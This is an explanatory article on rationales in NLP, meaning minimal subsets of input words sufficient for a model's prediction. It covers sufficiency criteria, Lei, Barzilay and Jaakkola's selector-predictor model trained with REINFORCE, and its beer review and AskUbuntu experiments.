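# Rationales as minimal input subsets: selecting the words that suffice for a text model's prediction

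## What a rationale is, and when a subset of words is enough

In natural language processing, a rationale is a small subset of the words in a text that is enough for a model to make the same prediction as it does from the whole text. Researchers extract rationales to explain neural networks, whose predictions depend on millions of numerical weights that people can't interpret by looking at them. A rationale explains a prediction in terms of the input words rather than the weights.

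*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) illustrates the idea with a beer review. The reviewer found the beer delicious, liked its color, noted that it had little carbonation and praised its caramel aroma, then gave it five stars for look and four for smell. If a model predicts the five stars for look, its rationale should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model should be able to make that prediction without the words about caramel, which have no bearing on look.

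*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the", GPT-2 predicts "constitutionality" as the next word. The words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" are enough for that prediction. As expected, "on Tuesday" isn't needed. It is less obvious that "rejected" isn't needed either, but courts also uphold challenges to constitutionality.

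The two examples come from different tasks. In text classification, a model takes a whole text and assigns it a label, such as "positive" or "negative", or a score, as in the beer example. GPT-2 does next-token prediction, which means using the text so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. One rationale per text is enough for a classifier, which makes a single prediction, but a language model makes a prediction at every position, each with its own rationale drawn from the words before it.

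### Words from the text, and who picks them

A rationale in this sense contains only words from the input. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, call such rationales extractive and distinguish them from abstractive ones, where a language model writes an explanation in new sentences. Some datasets, such as the commonsense question set CoS-E, include both highlighted snippets and free-text reasons. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) used only the snippets from CoS-E in *ERASER*, their benchmark of seven datasets for testing rationales. A subset of words asserts much less than a free-text reason, which can state, for instance, that the reviewer liked the color. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, state that their rationales only point to the information a model uses and do not try to summarize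 its internal operations.

People picked rationales out of texts by hand before neural networks did. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) took film reviews already labeled positive or negative and had annotators highlight words and phrases that indicate whether to see the film or avoid it. One sample negative rationale is "don't go see this movie". One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, highlighting about eight and a half phrases in each. They wanted to improve classifiers, not explain predictions. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

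However, a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on full reviews, and worse even than one trained on the reviews with the phrases removed. All the test reviews were full length, so some of that loss may come from the mismatch between short training texts and long test texts. Annotators also differed in what they marked. Individual annotators averaged between 5 and 11 phrases per review, and in a few cases one annotator's evidence for a positive verdict overlapped with another's evidence for a negative one. For example, a remark that a film comes together despite its numerous flaws could support either verdict. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) followed up with a probabilistic model of how a given annotator chooses what to highlight.

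Highlighting of this kind records what a person found convincing. It cannot explain a model's prediction, because the person chose the words without using the model. Lei and colleagues used no human highlighting in training. Their training data consist of reviews and star ratings, so the model has to select the words itself.

### Masks, and two ways of getting one

The usual notation for a choice of words is a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per word. For the three-word review "not bad beer", the mask 1, 1, 0 keeps "not" and "bad" and drops "beer". A three-word text has eight possible masks, but a text of 145 words, the average length in Lei and colleagues' beer data, has 2^145, or about 4 × 10^43, which is too many to try.

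The mask is also missing from the data. A beer website stores the review and the stars, but not which words go with which stars. This makes the mask a latent variable, a part of the model that is never observed and has to be inferred from what is.

One of the two main ways to get a mask is to use a select-then-predict model, which has two parts, usually both neural networks. The selector takes the whole text and outputs a mask, and the predictor makes the prediction from only the words the mask keeps, so every prediction comes with a rationale. Lei and colleagues' model has this design. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) also use it in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, and they train the two parts separately.

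The alternative is to search for a subset of words, a post-hoc rationale, that gives the same prediction from an existing model. Carter and colleagues do this with classifiers, and Vafa and colleagues with language models. Both searches need only the probabilities the model returns for chosen words, not its weights or gradients.

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the rationale, so the remaining words cannot have influenced it directly. A post-hoc rationale is selected for a model that made its prediction from the whole text. It shows what that model does when given only the selected words, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about how the model made its original prediction.

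### What the subset has to preserve

Suppose a classifier gives "not bad beer" a 0.85 probability of being positive, and gives the following probabilities when it receives only some of the words.

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.55 |
| not | 0.45 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| beer | 0.60 |
| not, bad | 0.80 |
| not, beer | 0.45 |
| bad, beer | 0.12 |
| not, bad, beer | 0.85 |

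The 0.55 in the first row is the classifier's score when it has no words to go on, as might happen if slightly more than half of its training reviews were positive. The table assumes that words can be removed without disrupting the model, which is a separate problem. The other scores follow ordinary English, in which "bad" is negative by itself and "not" reverses it.

A subset of words is sufficient if the model still makes the required prediction when given only those words. Papers define the required prediction differently, and the definition affects which subsets count as sufficient.

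Vafa and colleagues require the model's top answer to stay the same. With two labels, the probability of "positive" must therefore stay above 0.5. Four subsets in the table meet this requirement: "not bad beer", "not bad", "beer", and the empty subset, which is the smallest. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) uses a probabilistic version of this requirement, in which the predicted class must hold with high probability while the unselected parts of the input vary at random.

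Carter and colleagues set a threshold that the probability has to reach. At a threshold of 0.75, only "not bad" and the full review pass. The shorter of the two is "not bad", which is also the answer most people would give. But this result depends on the threshold the user chooses, and at 0.82 only the full review would be sufficient.

A stricter requirement is that the rationale preserve the whole probability distribution. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) defines a rationale as sufficient when every label has the same probability given the rationale as it has given the full text. This condition concerns the true label's probabilities in the data, not the outputs of a particular network. If we apply it to the classifier in the table anyway, only the full review qualifies, because 0.80 is not equal to 0.85. In practice one would accept a small gap.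 With two labels, this requirement differs only modestly from a threshold, though a subset that raised the probability of "positive" to 0.99 would pass the threshold and fail to match the distribution. The difference is much larger for GPT-2, which chooses among about 50,000 tokens, because a subset can keep "constitutionality" as the most likely token while reordering all the tokens below it.

Finally, a subset may have to predict the true label, regardless of the model's prediction. Suppose the person who wrote "not bad beer" gave it a low rating, so the correct label is "negative" and the classifier's prediction of "positive" is wrong. The single word that best predicts the correct label is "bad", which gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. But "bad" is evidence against "positive", so it doesn't explain the classifier's prediction.

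Lei and colleagues switch between these last two ideas and say little about the difference. Under their definition, a rationale must give nearly the same output as the full text, but their training objective compares the output on the rationale with the reviewer's actual rating. These criteria are almost equivalent when the model is accurate. They differ when the model makes mistakes, which are the predictions people most want explained.

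Besides being sufficient, a rationale can be comprehensive, meaning that the unselected words hold no useful evidence for the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* defines this using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On average over texts, the label's entropy must be higher given the unselected words than given the rationale, by at least a fixed margin. For the single review in the table, the entropy is 0.72 bits given "not bad" and 0.97 given "beer", which is close to the maximum of 1, so "beer" holds little evidence about the label.

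DeYoung and colleagues measure both properties as differences in probability. Their sufficiency score is the probability from the full text minus the probability from the rationale alone, so for "not bad" it is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, and lower is better. Their comprehensiveness score is the probability from the full text minus the probability from the text without the rationale, here 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and higher is better. A rationale can do well on one score and poorly on the other. Removing only "not" lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.12, so its comprehensiveness score is 0.73, much higher than for "not bad". But "not" alone gives a probability of only 0.45, so its sufficiency score is 0.40, much worse than for "not bad".

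### The smallest subset or the cheapest

With a target fixed, there are two common ways to write down the search. One is a hard constraint: among all subsets that meet the target, take the one with the fewest words. If S is a subset, |S| the number of words in it and p(ŷ | S) the probability of the model's own prediction ŷ given those words, the problem with a threshold τ is

minimize |S| subject to p(ŷ | S) ≥ τ.

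Vafa and colleagues use the same form but replace the threshold with the top-answer requirement. They note that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does so quickly for every text.

The other way is a penalty. Every subset gets a loss, which is small when the words predict the label y well, plus a price λ for each word it keeps:

minimize −log p(y | S) + λ|S|.

Lei and colleagues use this form, with squared error as the loss and a second penalty that grows each time the mask switches between 0 and 1, so that the selected words tend to form phrases. Any subset is allowed. A word stays in if, given the other selected words, it lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalties.

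The price decides a great deal. These are the costs for the four subsets in the running example that favor "positive", with natural logarithms and "positive" as the label:

| Price per word | none | beer | not, bad | not, bad, beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.32 | **0.31** |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 | **0.42** | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The best choice is the whole review if the penalty per word is below about 0.06, and no words at all if it is above about 0.19. "Not bad" is the best choice only between those values, and the range would be different for another text. "Beer" is never the best choice under a per-word penalty. A third way to pose the problem is to cap the number of words, and a cap of one would select "beer".

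This helps explain Jain and colleagues' finding that two trained select-then-predict models, including Lei and colleagues', tended to drift toward selecting either the whole text or none of it. A badly set penalty per selected word can cause this. It is probably not the only cause, since those models are also hard to train, and training problems can produce the same result even when the penalty is reasonable.

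### Empty rationales

Vafa and colleagues prefer the hard constraint partly because the penalty form sometimes returns an empty rationale. The constraint guarantees that the rationale is sufficient, but a sufficient rationale can also be empty. In the table, the classifier leans toward "positive" before it gets any words, so none are needed if only the top answer must stay the same. The search used by Vafa and colleagues avoids empty rationales because it starts with the token just before the one being predicted, whose internal representation GPT-2 uses to make the prediction. This is enough to explain the "the" in the "constitutionality" example.

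Other authors handle this case by definition. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) rules out the empty set. In the running example, with the top-answer target unchanged, the smallest rationale then becomes "beer", at 0.60. This is arguably worse than an empty rationale, since it suggests that the word "beer" made the review positive. Carter and colleagues return no rationale when a blank input already meets the threshold. They reason that the decision is then a sort of default that the model would reach for many inputs, and that it is hard to say what in this particular text is responsible for it.

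Raising the threshold to 0.75 also rules out the empty answer, but it changes the question from which words keep the prediction positive to which words make the model this confident. The two questions have different correct answers here.

### Smallest, irreducible and tied

Authors often call a rationale "minimal", but the word has more than one meaning. The strongest is that no sufficient subset of the text has fewer words. A weaker one is that removing any single word from the rationale makes it insufficient.

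The running example shows the difference. With the top-answer target, the subset "not bad" gives a probability of 0.80. Removing "not" lowers it to 0.10, and removing "bad" lowers it to 0.45, so neither word can be removed alone. But both can be removed together, because the empty subset gives 0.55. This is possible only because adding a word can lower the probability. Adding "not" to the empty subset lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45, and adding "bad" to "beer" lowers it from 0.60 to 0.12. If adding words never lowered the probability, a rationale from which no single word could be removed would never contain a smaller sufficient subset.

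*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) defines a minimal sufficient subset by a condition between the two: removing any number of words from the rationale must never leave a subset that gives the same prediction. Carter and colleagues also aim for that condition, but they prove only that no single word can be removed from their search's result without losing sufficiency, and that the result is the smallest sufficient subset the search visited. Their search deletes words one at a time, always choosing the word whose removal leaves the probability highest, and continues after the prediction first fails because it may recover. In the table, the probabilities along that path are 0.85, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.55.

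Even a rationale that meets Camburu and colleagues' condition may not be the smallest. Suppose the text is "excellent not bad beer" and "excellent" alone reaches 0.75. "Not bad" still meets the condition because no smaller subset of it reaches 0.75, but it uses two words where one would be enough.

An input can also have several equally good rationales. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a simple rule-based model that scores the taste of a beer by the strongest sentiment word attached to it, with "good" and "refreshing" both worth 0.6. For "Tastes good, refreshing", the pair "Tastes", "good" and the pair "Tastes", "refreshing" are each sufficient, and nothing in the model favors either. Vafa and colleagues accept any one solution when there are several. Carter and colleagues collect more than one, and show a beer review with three rationales for its aroma score, but they do not allow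 two rationales to share a word. If their method found the pair with "good" first, it could not return the pair with "refreshing", because both contain "Tastes".

So a word's absence from a rationale is weak evidence that the model ignored it. In a stronger example from Camburu and colleagues, a model adds up scores for each aspect of a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste". The appearance contributes 1, the smell 0.6 and the taste −0.6, so the total is 1. The only minimal sufficient subset consists of "amazing" and "appearance", although by construction the model also used the smell and the taste.

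### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing or if it matches what they would have chosen. The phrases that Zaidan and colleagues' annotators highlighted are plausible almost by definition, but a classifier may not rely on them.

Either property can occur without the other. For example, the selector in a select-then-predict model might pass only the word "beer" to the predictor, which then answers "positive" with probability 0.60. The rationale "beer" faithfully reports the words the predictor received, but no reader would find it a good reason for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question, and offer their sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores as a starting point.

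Sufficiency alone is a weak test of whether a rationale explains a model's prediction. Suppose a model answers "positive" to every text of fewer than four words. For the text "not bad beer", the rationale "not bad" would seem plausible to a reader, and it is sufficient because the model also answers "positive" when given only those two words. But it is the wrong explanation, because the model is responding to the text's length. The smallest sufficient subset is the empty one, which looks like a failure of the method but is more accurate.

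## Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's model: one network selects words, another predicts from them

A classifier trained on whole reviews can behave oddly when given only a few words. Lei and colleagues avoid this by training their predictor on fragments from the start. A second network, the selector, chooses the fragments, and the two networks train together on reviews and their ratings. In their 2016 paper, they call the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder".

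Both networks are recurrent, meaning they process a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language processing, but the two-part design is still used. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), a paper on distilling rationales, cites the model a decade later.

### How the selector chooses words

The selector processes the review in both directions. At each word it has two states, each a list of numbers. One summarizes the text up to that word, and the other summarizes the text from that word to the end. A final layer converts the two states into the probability that the word goes into the rationale:

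p(zₜ = 1 | x) = σ(w · [fₜ, bₜ] + c)

Here x is the text, zₜ is the mask's entry for word t, fₜ and bₜ are the forward and backward states, w and c are learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Because the states depend on the surrounding text, the same word can get different probabilities in different places. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012), which introduced the beer data, includes a review that begins "Dark brown with a light tan head" and later mentions an "aroma of dark fruit". A selector for look should give the first "dark" a high probability and the second a low one.

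The selector then draws a mask at random from these probabilities. In the simpler version of the model, it draws each word's value independently, so the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities of its values. If the words of "not bad beer" have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the mask 1, 1, 0 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Independent draws can split a phrase. Suppose "not" and "bad" each have probability 0.5. A quarter of the draws then keep "not" alone and another quarter keep "bad" alone, which points the predictor toward the wrong rating. Lei and colleagues therefore also built a sequential version, which goes through the words in order and makes each probability depend on the choices so far:

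p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

The sequential selector can keep "bad" with probability 1 after keeping "not" and probability 0 after dropping "not". Each word still appears in half of the draws, but the two are always kept or dropped together. This requires a small recurrent layer with 30 numbers in its state, which raises the selector's size from 323,000 to 358,000 parameters. The advantage over independent draws shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, because independent draws then produce nearly the same selection each time.

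### What a mask costs

The predictor processes only the words that the mask keeps and converts its final state into a rating. Its recurrent unit comes from *Semi-supervised Question Retrieval with Gated Convolutions* (Lei, Joshi and colleagues, 2015). The unit keeps weighted averages of single words and of word pairs, adjacent or not, and a learned gate sets how much each new word changes these averages.

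Stars run from 0 to 5, and Lei and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so that 3.5 stars becomes 0.7. If ŷ(z) is the predicted rating given mask z and y is the reviewer's rating, the cost of the mask is

C(z) = (ŷ(z) − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error. A prediction half a star off has an error of 0.1 on the rescaled range and a loss of 0.01, and a prediction a full star off has a loss of 0.04. When the model predicts several ratings at once, this term is the sum of their squared errors.

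The second term adds a penalty of λ₁ for each word in the rationale. The third adds a penalty of λ₂ for each break, a place where the mask switches from 0 to 1 or back. The mask 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 has two breaks, and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has four.

For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at the middle value, 0.0003, a rationale of 20 words in two phrases, neither at the edge of the review, has a penalty of 20 × 0.0003 for the words and 4 × 0.0006 for the breaks, or 0.0084 in total. The same number of words scattered one by one would have 40 breaks and a penalty of 0.030. Keeping all of a 145-word review creates no breaks but has a penalty of 0.0435, slightly more than the penalty for a prediction that is a full star off.

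At these settings, selecting a word next to an existing phrase adds 0.0003 to the penalty, and selecting an isolated word adds 0.0015. Filling a gap of up to three words between two phrases lowers the penalty, because it removes two breaks, which together add as much as four words. The rationales will therefore tend to include some filler. An "a" or "with" in the middle of a selected phrase may be there because leaving it out would have raised the penalty, so its presence is weak evidence that the predictor uses it.

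The penalty weights can be interpreted only relative to the loss. For a second task, question retrieval, Lei and colleagues used a different loss and tried values of λ₁ from 0.008 to 0.015, at least 20 times those for the beer reviews.

### The selector's gradient

The selector produces a probability distribution over masks, so training minimizes the average cost over that distribution. For one review, this expected cost is

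E[C] = Σ p(z) C(z)

where the sum runs over all masks. (When the predictor is a classifier and the loss is a negative log-probability, minimizing the expected loss also raises a lower bound on the likelihood of the labels, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out.)

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backward from the loss to calculate how a small change in each weight would change it. This fails here because the mask contains only zeros and ones. If a word's probability of being selected rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the drawn mask and the loss stay the same in 99 draws out of 100, and in the remaining draw the word is added. Backpropagation therefore can't pass through the drawn mask to the selector's weights.

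The expected cost, however, does change smoothly. Let θ be one of the selector's weights. Once a mask is fixed, its cost doesn't depend on θ, so only the mask's probability changes:

dE[C]/dθ = Σ C(z) · dp(z)/dθ

This is exact, but the sum has one term for every mask, far too many to compute for a review of average length. The usual remedy for an impossible sum is to draw a few cases at random and average them. That requires each term to carry its own probability p(z) as a factor, which these terms don't. The derivative of a logarithm supplies it. Since d log p(z)/dθ equals dp(z)/dθ divided by p(z), we can replace dp(z)/dθ with p(z) · d log p(z)/dθ:

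dE[C]/dθ = Σ p(z) · C(z) · d log p(z)/dθ = E[C(z) · d log p(z)/dθ]

The gradient is now an average over masks drawn from the selector. Training draws a few masks for each review, runs the predictor on each, multiplies each loss by the derivative of that mask's log-probability, and averages the results to estimate this gradient. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, however few masks it uses.

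This is called the score-function estimator because statisticians call d log p(z)/dθ the score. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing nuclear reactors. It needs only the value of the cost function for each draw, so it works even when that function is a black box. In machine learning it is often called REINFORCE, a name from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992). Williams proved that the average update of such an algorithm points in a direction that improves the expected reward.

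The predictor is easier to train because the loss for a fixed mask is a smooth function of the predictor's weights. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient, which training averages over the same masks. Lei and colleagues call the whole procedure doubly stochastic because it samples a batch of reviews and then samples masks for each review.

### A two-word example

To check the estimator by hand, suppose the text is "lovely Tuesday", the selector keeps each word independently with probability 0.5, and the penalty is 0.05 per selected word, with none for breaks. The predictor's loss is 0.01 if it receives "lovely" and 0.25 if it doesn't, whether or not it receives "Tuesday", so "Tuesday" doesn't help the prediction.

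The four masks are equally likely and have costs of 0.25, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.11, so the expected cost is 0.18. The exact gradient with respect to a word's selection probability is the average cost with the word minus the average cost without it. For "lovely", this is (0.06 + 0.11) / 2 − (0.25 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.085 − 0.275 = −0.19. For "Tuesday", it is 0.205 − 0.155 = +0.05.

The score-function estimator should give the same numbers. If a word is kept with probability p, the derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to p is 1/p when the draw keeps the word and −1/(1 − p) when it drops it. At p = 0.5 these are +2 and −2, so each estimate below is the mask's cost times +2 or −2.

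| Mask drawn | Loss | Price | Cost | Estimate for "lovely" | Estimate for "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| lovely | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| both | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| **average** | | | **0.18** | **−0.19** | **+0.05** |

The averages match. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of keeping "lovely" and lowers the probability of keeping "Tuesday". If p and q are these two probabilities, the expected cost in this example is 0.25 − 0.19p + 0.05q, so the gradient is the same for all values of p and q. Training therefore continues until the selector always keeps "lovely" and always drops "Tuesday", at a cost of 0.06.

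The +0.05 gradient for "Tuesday" comes entirely from the penalty on each selected word. Without that penalty, the gradient would be zero and training would not remove "Tuesday" from the rationale. With a penalty above 0.24 per word, training would also remove "lovely", because selecting it lowers the prediction loss by only 0.24.

A single draw gives an unreliable estimate of the gradient. Two of the four estimates for "Tuesday" have the wrong sign, and so do two of the four for "lovely". The estimates for "Tuesday" have a standard deviation of 0.41, about eight times the size of the gradient itself. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the gradient would take around 265 draws. Most of the noise comes from whether the same draw included "lovely", which changes the cost by 0.19.

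A longer text makes this worse, because the choices for all the other words add noise to each word's estimate. Mohamed and colleagues explain that, in general, parts of the loss that a parameter doesn't influence still add variance to its gradient estimate.

A simple improvement is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every cost before multiplying. Williams includes one in his general algorithm. It leaves the average estimate unchanged, since the +2s and −2s cancel. With a baseline of 0.18, the four estimates for "lovely" become −0.14, −0.24, −0.24 and −0.14, all with the right sign. For "Tuesday" the standard deviation falls from 0.41 to 0.19, and about 58 draws would be enough instead of 265. Lei and colleagues don't use a baseline in their derivation, and they mention such techniques only as a way to make training more stable.

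The example also holds the predictor's four losses fixed. In real training they keep changing, because the predictor learns from whatever masks the selector samples, and the two networks can converge on a poor selection of words.

### The beer reviews

The main experiment uses 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Reviewers give separate star ratings for appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) and taste, as well as an overall rating. The test set consists of 994 of these reviews, in which each sentence is labeled with the aspect it discusses.

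McAuley and colleagues first paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 9,245 sentences from 1,000 reviews, but the workers agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time. They then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer, and these two agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The labels are therefore reliable, but they record what a sentence is about, and nobody marked which words justify the rating.

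Before extracting rationales, Lei and colleagues checked how well networks predict the ratings from full reviews. Their recurrent network had a mean squared error of 0.0087, a typical error of just under half a star. A linear classifier using single words and word pairs had an error of 0.0154 when trained on the same amount of data, and 0.0100 when trained on six times as much. They then trained the joint model to predict all the ratings at once, and its error came close to the full-text network's when it kept only a small share of the words.

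People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell and look too. The correlation between two ratings averages 63.5% and reaches 79.1% for taste and overall impression. This is a problem for rationales about a single aspect, because a model can predict the appearance rating fairly well from words about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore changed the training data. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four, then kept the reviews where the regression was most wrong, such as those of a beer that looks good but tastes bad. This left about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, around 5% of the total. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% even in the selected reviews.

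Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a separate model on each subset and measured precision, the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. If 19 words of a 20-word rationale for appearance come from sentences about appearance, its precision is 95%.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
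| Selector, independent | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, sequential | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All the methods selected about the same amount of text, 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. The sequential selector learned faster than the independent one, but they performed similarly in the end. Both had low precision in the first few passes through the data and then improved quickly. Lei and colleagues decided when to stop training using the value of the training objective on separate reviews, without the sentence labels, so the labels didn't affect which models they chose.

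These are good results for a model that never received a label for a word or sentence. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) reports that the annotated text averages 22.6 words per review for appearance, 18.4 for smell and 13.4 for palate, in reviews that average 126.8 words. Words picked at random would have a precision of only about 18%, 15% and 11%. Bastings and colleagues also replicated the result, getting 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% when they rebuilt the sequential version.

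The comparison with attention is less informative than the gap suggests. An attention model gives every word a weight and predicts from a weighted average over the whole text. Lei and colleagues took the highest-weighted words as its rationale. But training did not reward the attention model for concentrating its weight on a few words, whereas it penalized the selector for every word it kept. The experiment shows that training a model to select words gives better selections than taking them from the weights of a model trained for something else, which is useful to know but not very surprising.

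Sentence-level precision is also a lenient measure. One test review contains the sentence "the hop smell was excellent and enticing". A smell rationale consisting of "the", "hop" and "was" would have a precision of 100%, although it leaves out the words that explain the rating. Precision also doesn't account for annotated words that a rationale misses. A smell rationale that selects 7% of a 127-word review has about nine words, so even with perfect precision it would contain only about half of the annotated text. Later papers often report F1, which is high only if a rationale both avoids wrong words and finds most of the right ones. *FR* (2022), for instance, reports an F1 of 82.8% for appearance, with rationales about as long as the human annotations.

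The result for palate may be weaker partly because there are fewer words about palate to find. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues reached 89.8% with a different training method while selecting the same share of words, 7%.

Lei and colleagues measured prediction error with a model for all the ratings at once, but their precision figures come from models for single aspects, and they give no prediction errors for those. Later studies partly fill this gap. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a version of the model that kept 10% of the words classified the sentiment of beer reviews correctly 82.05% of the time, compared with 87.59% for the whole text. Bastings and colleagues found a similar loss when sorting single sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The selector trained with REINFORCE scored 42.2% when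 it kept around 40% of the words, compared with 47.4% for the full-text model. Short rationales from this kind of model are close to sufficient on average, but they lose some predictions.

The precision figures show that the selector finds the right part of the review when the ratings for different aspects are made less correlated. They don't show what it would select from ordinary reviews, where words about taste also predict the rating for appearance. Because the labels come from readers, agreement with them is evidence that the rationales are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

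### Finding similar questions on AskUbuntu

The second experiment uses questions from AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system where many questions repeat earlier ones. The data have no labels for sentences or words, so Lei and colleagues judged the rationales by how useful they were. There are about 167,000 questions, with titles of around 7 words and bodies of around 60. The bodies contain many details irrelevant to the problem, such as the make of someone's laptop.

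Here the predictor outputs a vector for each question instead of a rating. Two questions count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Training uses 16,000 pairs of questions that forum users marked as similar. It pushes the vectors of each pair closer together than those of randomly chosen questions. As before, the selector chooses the words from which the predictor computes the vector.

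At test time the model ranks 20 candidates for each of 200 questions. On average, 5.5 of the 20 are truly similar to the question. The score is mean average precision (MAP). For each similar candidate, MAP uses the share of candidates from the top of the ranking through that one that are similar. It averages these shares for each question, then takes the mean over all questions, given here as a percentage. For example, if a question has two similar candidates, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. The development set, which the researchers used to choose settings, has another 200 questions.

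| Text used | Share of words | MAP, development | MAP, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Full body | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent, short | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent, best on development | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Sequential, short | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Sequential, best on development | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

Lei and colleagues treat the title as an upper limit, since it is a summary by the person who asked the question. They write that rationales reach a MAP of up to 56.5%, close to that of the titles. In the table, this is the development score, and it equals the titles' score. On the test set, the best rationales score 55.6%, 2.6 points above the full body and 4.4 below the titles. The short sequential rationales beat the full body by 1.6 points, and one of the four models scores slightly below the full body.

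Margins this small could be due to chance, since there are only 200 questions and no error bars. Titles beat bodies by 2.3 points on one set of 200 questions and by 7.0 on the other, so the choice of questions alone can move a comparison by several points. Lei, Joshi and colleagues report a test MAP of 56.0 for BM25, a simpler, standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share. That is slightly higher than the score for any of the rationales in the table, but the comparison is rough because the two papers may not have given their methods exactly the same text.

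The safer conclusion is that a tenth of the words did about as well as the full body. That still supports the claim that rationales can be sufficient, and the paper's examples make it plausible. Some rationales contain error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are very helpful for finding someone with the same problem.

If the improvement over the full body is real, though, it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a rationale give nearly the same output as the whole text. Rationales that retrieve better than the full body must rank some candidates differently, so they can't explain the rankings a full-text model would have made. They explain the rankings of a new model that uses fewer words and may perform better as a result.

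## The rationale as a latent variable, and other ways to train the selector

Lei and colleagues describe the rationale as a latent variable, and in their model the term has an exact meaning. The selector draws a mask z with probability p(z | x), and the predictor then gives the label y a probability p(y | x, z). Because the data don't include the mask, one has to add up the contributions of all the masks to find the probability that the whole model gives to a label:

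p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

This sum is the marginal likelihood, and the standard way to train a latent-variable model is to maximize its logarithm. Lei and colleagues instead minimize the expected loss, a related but stricter objective.

### Averaging before or after the logarithm

For a classifier whose loss is −log p(y | x, z), minimizing the expected loss means maximizing the average of log p(y | x, z) over masks. The marginal likelihood averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards. The logarithm's curve bends downward, so the average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and Bastings and colleagues use it to relate the two objectives:

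log Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) ≥ Σ p(z | x) · log p(y | x, z)

Suppose the selector draws one of two masks, each with probability 0.5, and the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The logarithm of the average probability, 0.5, is −0.69, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. If the selector always draws the first mask, both are −0.11.

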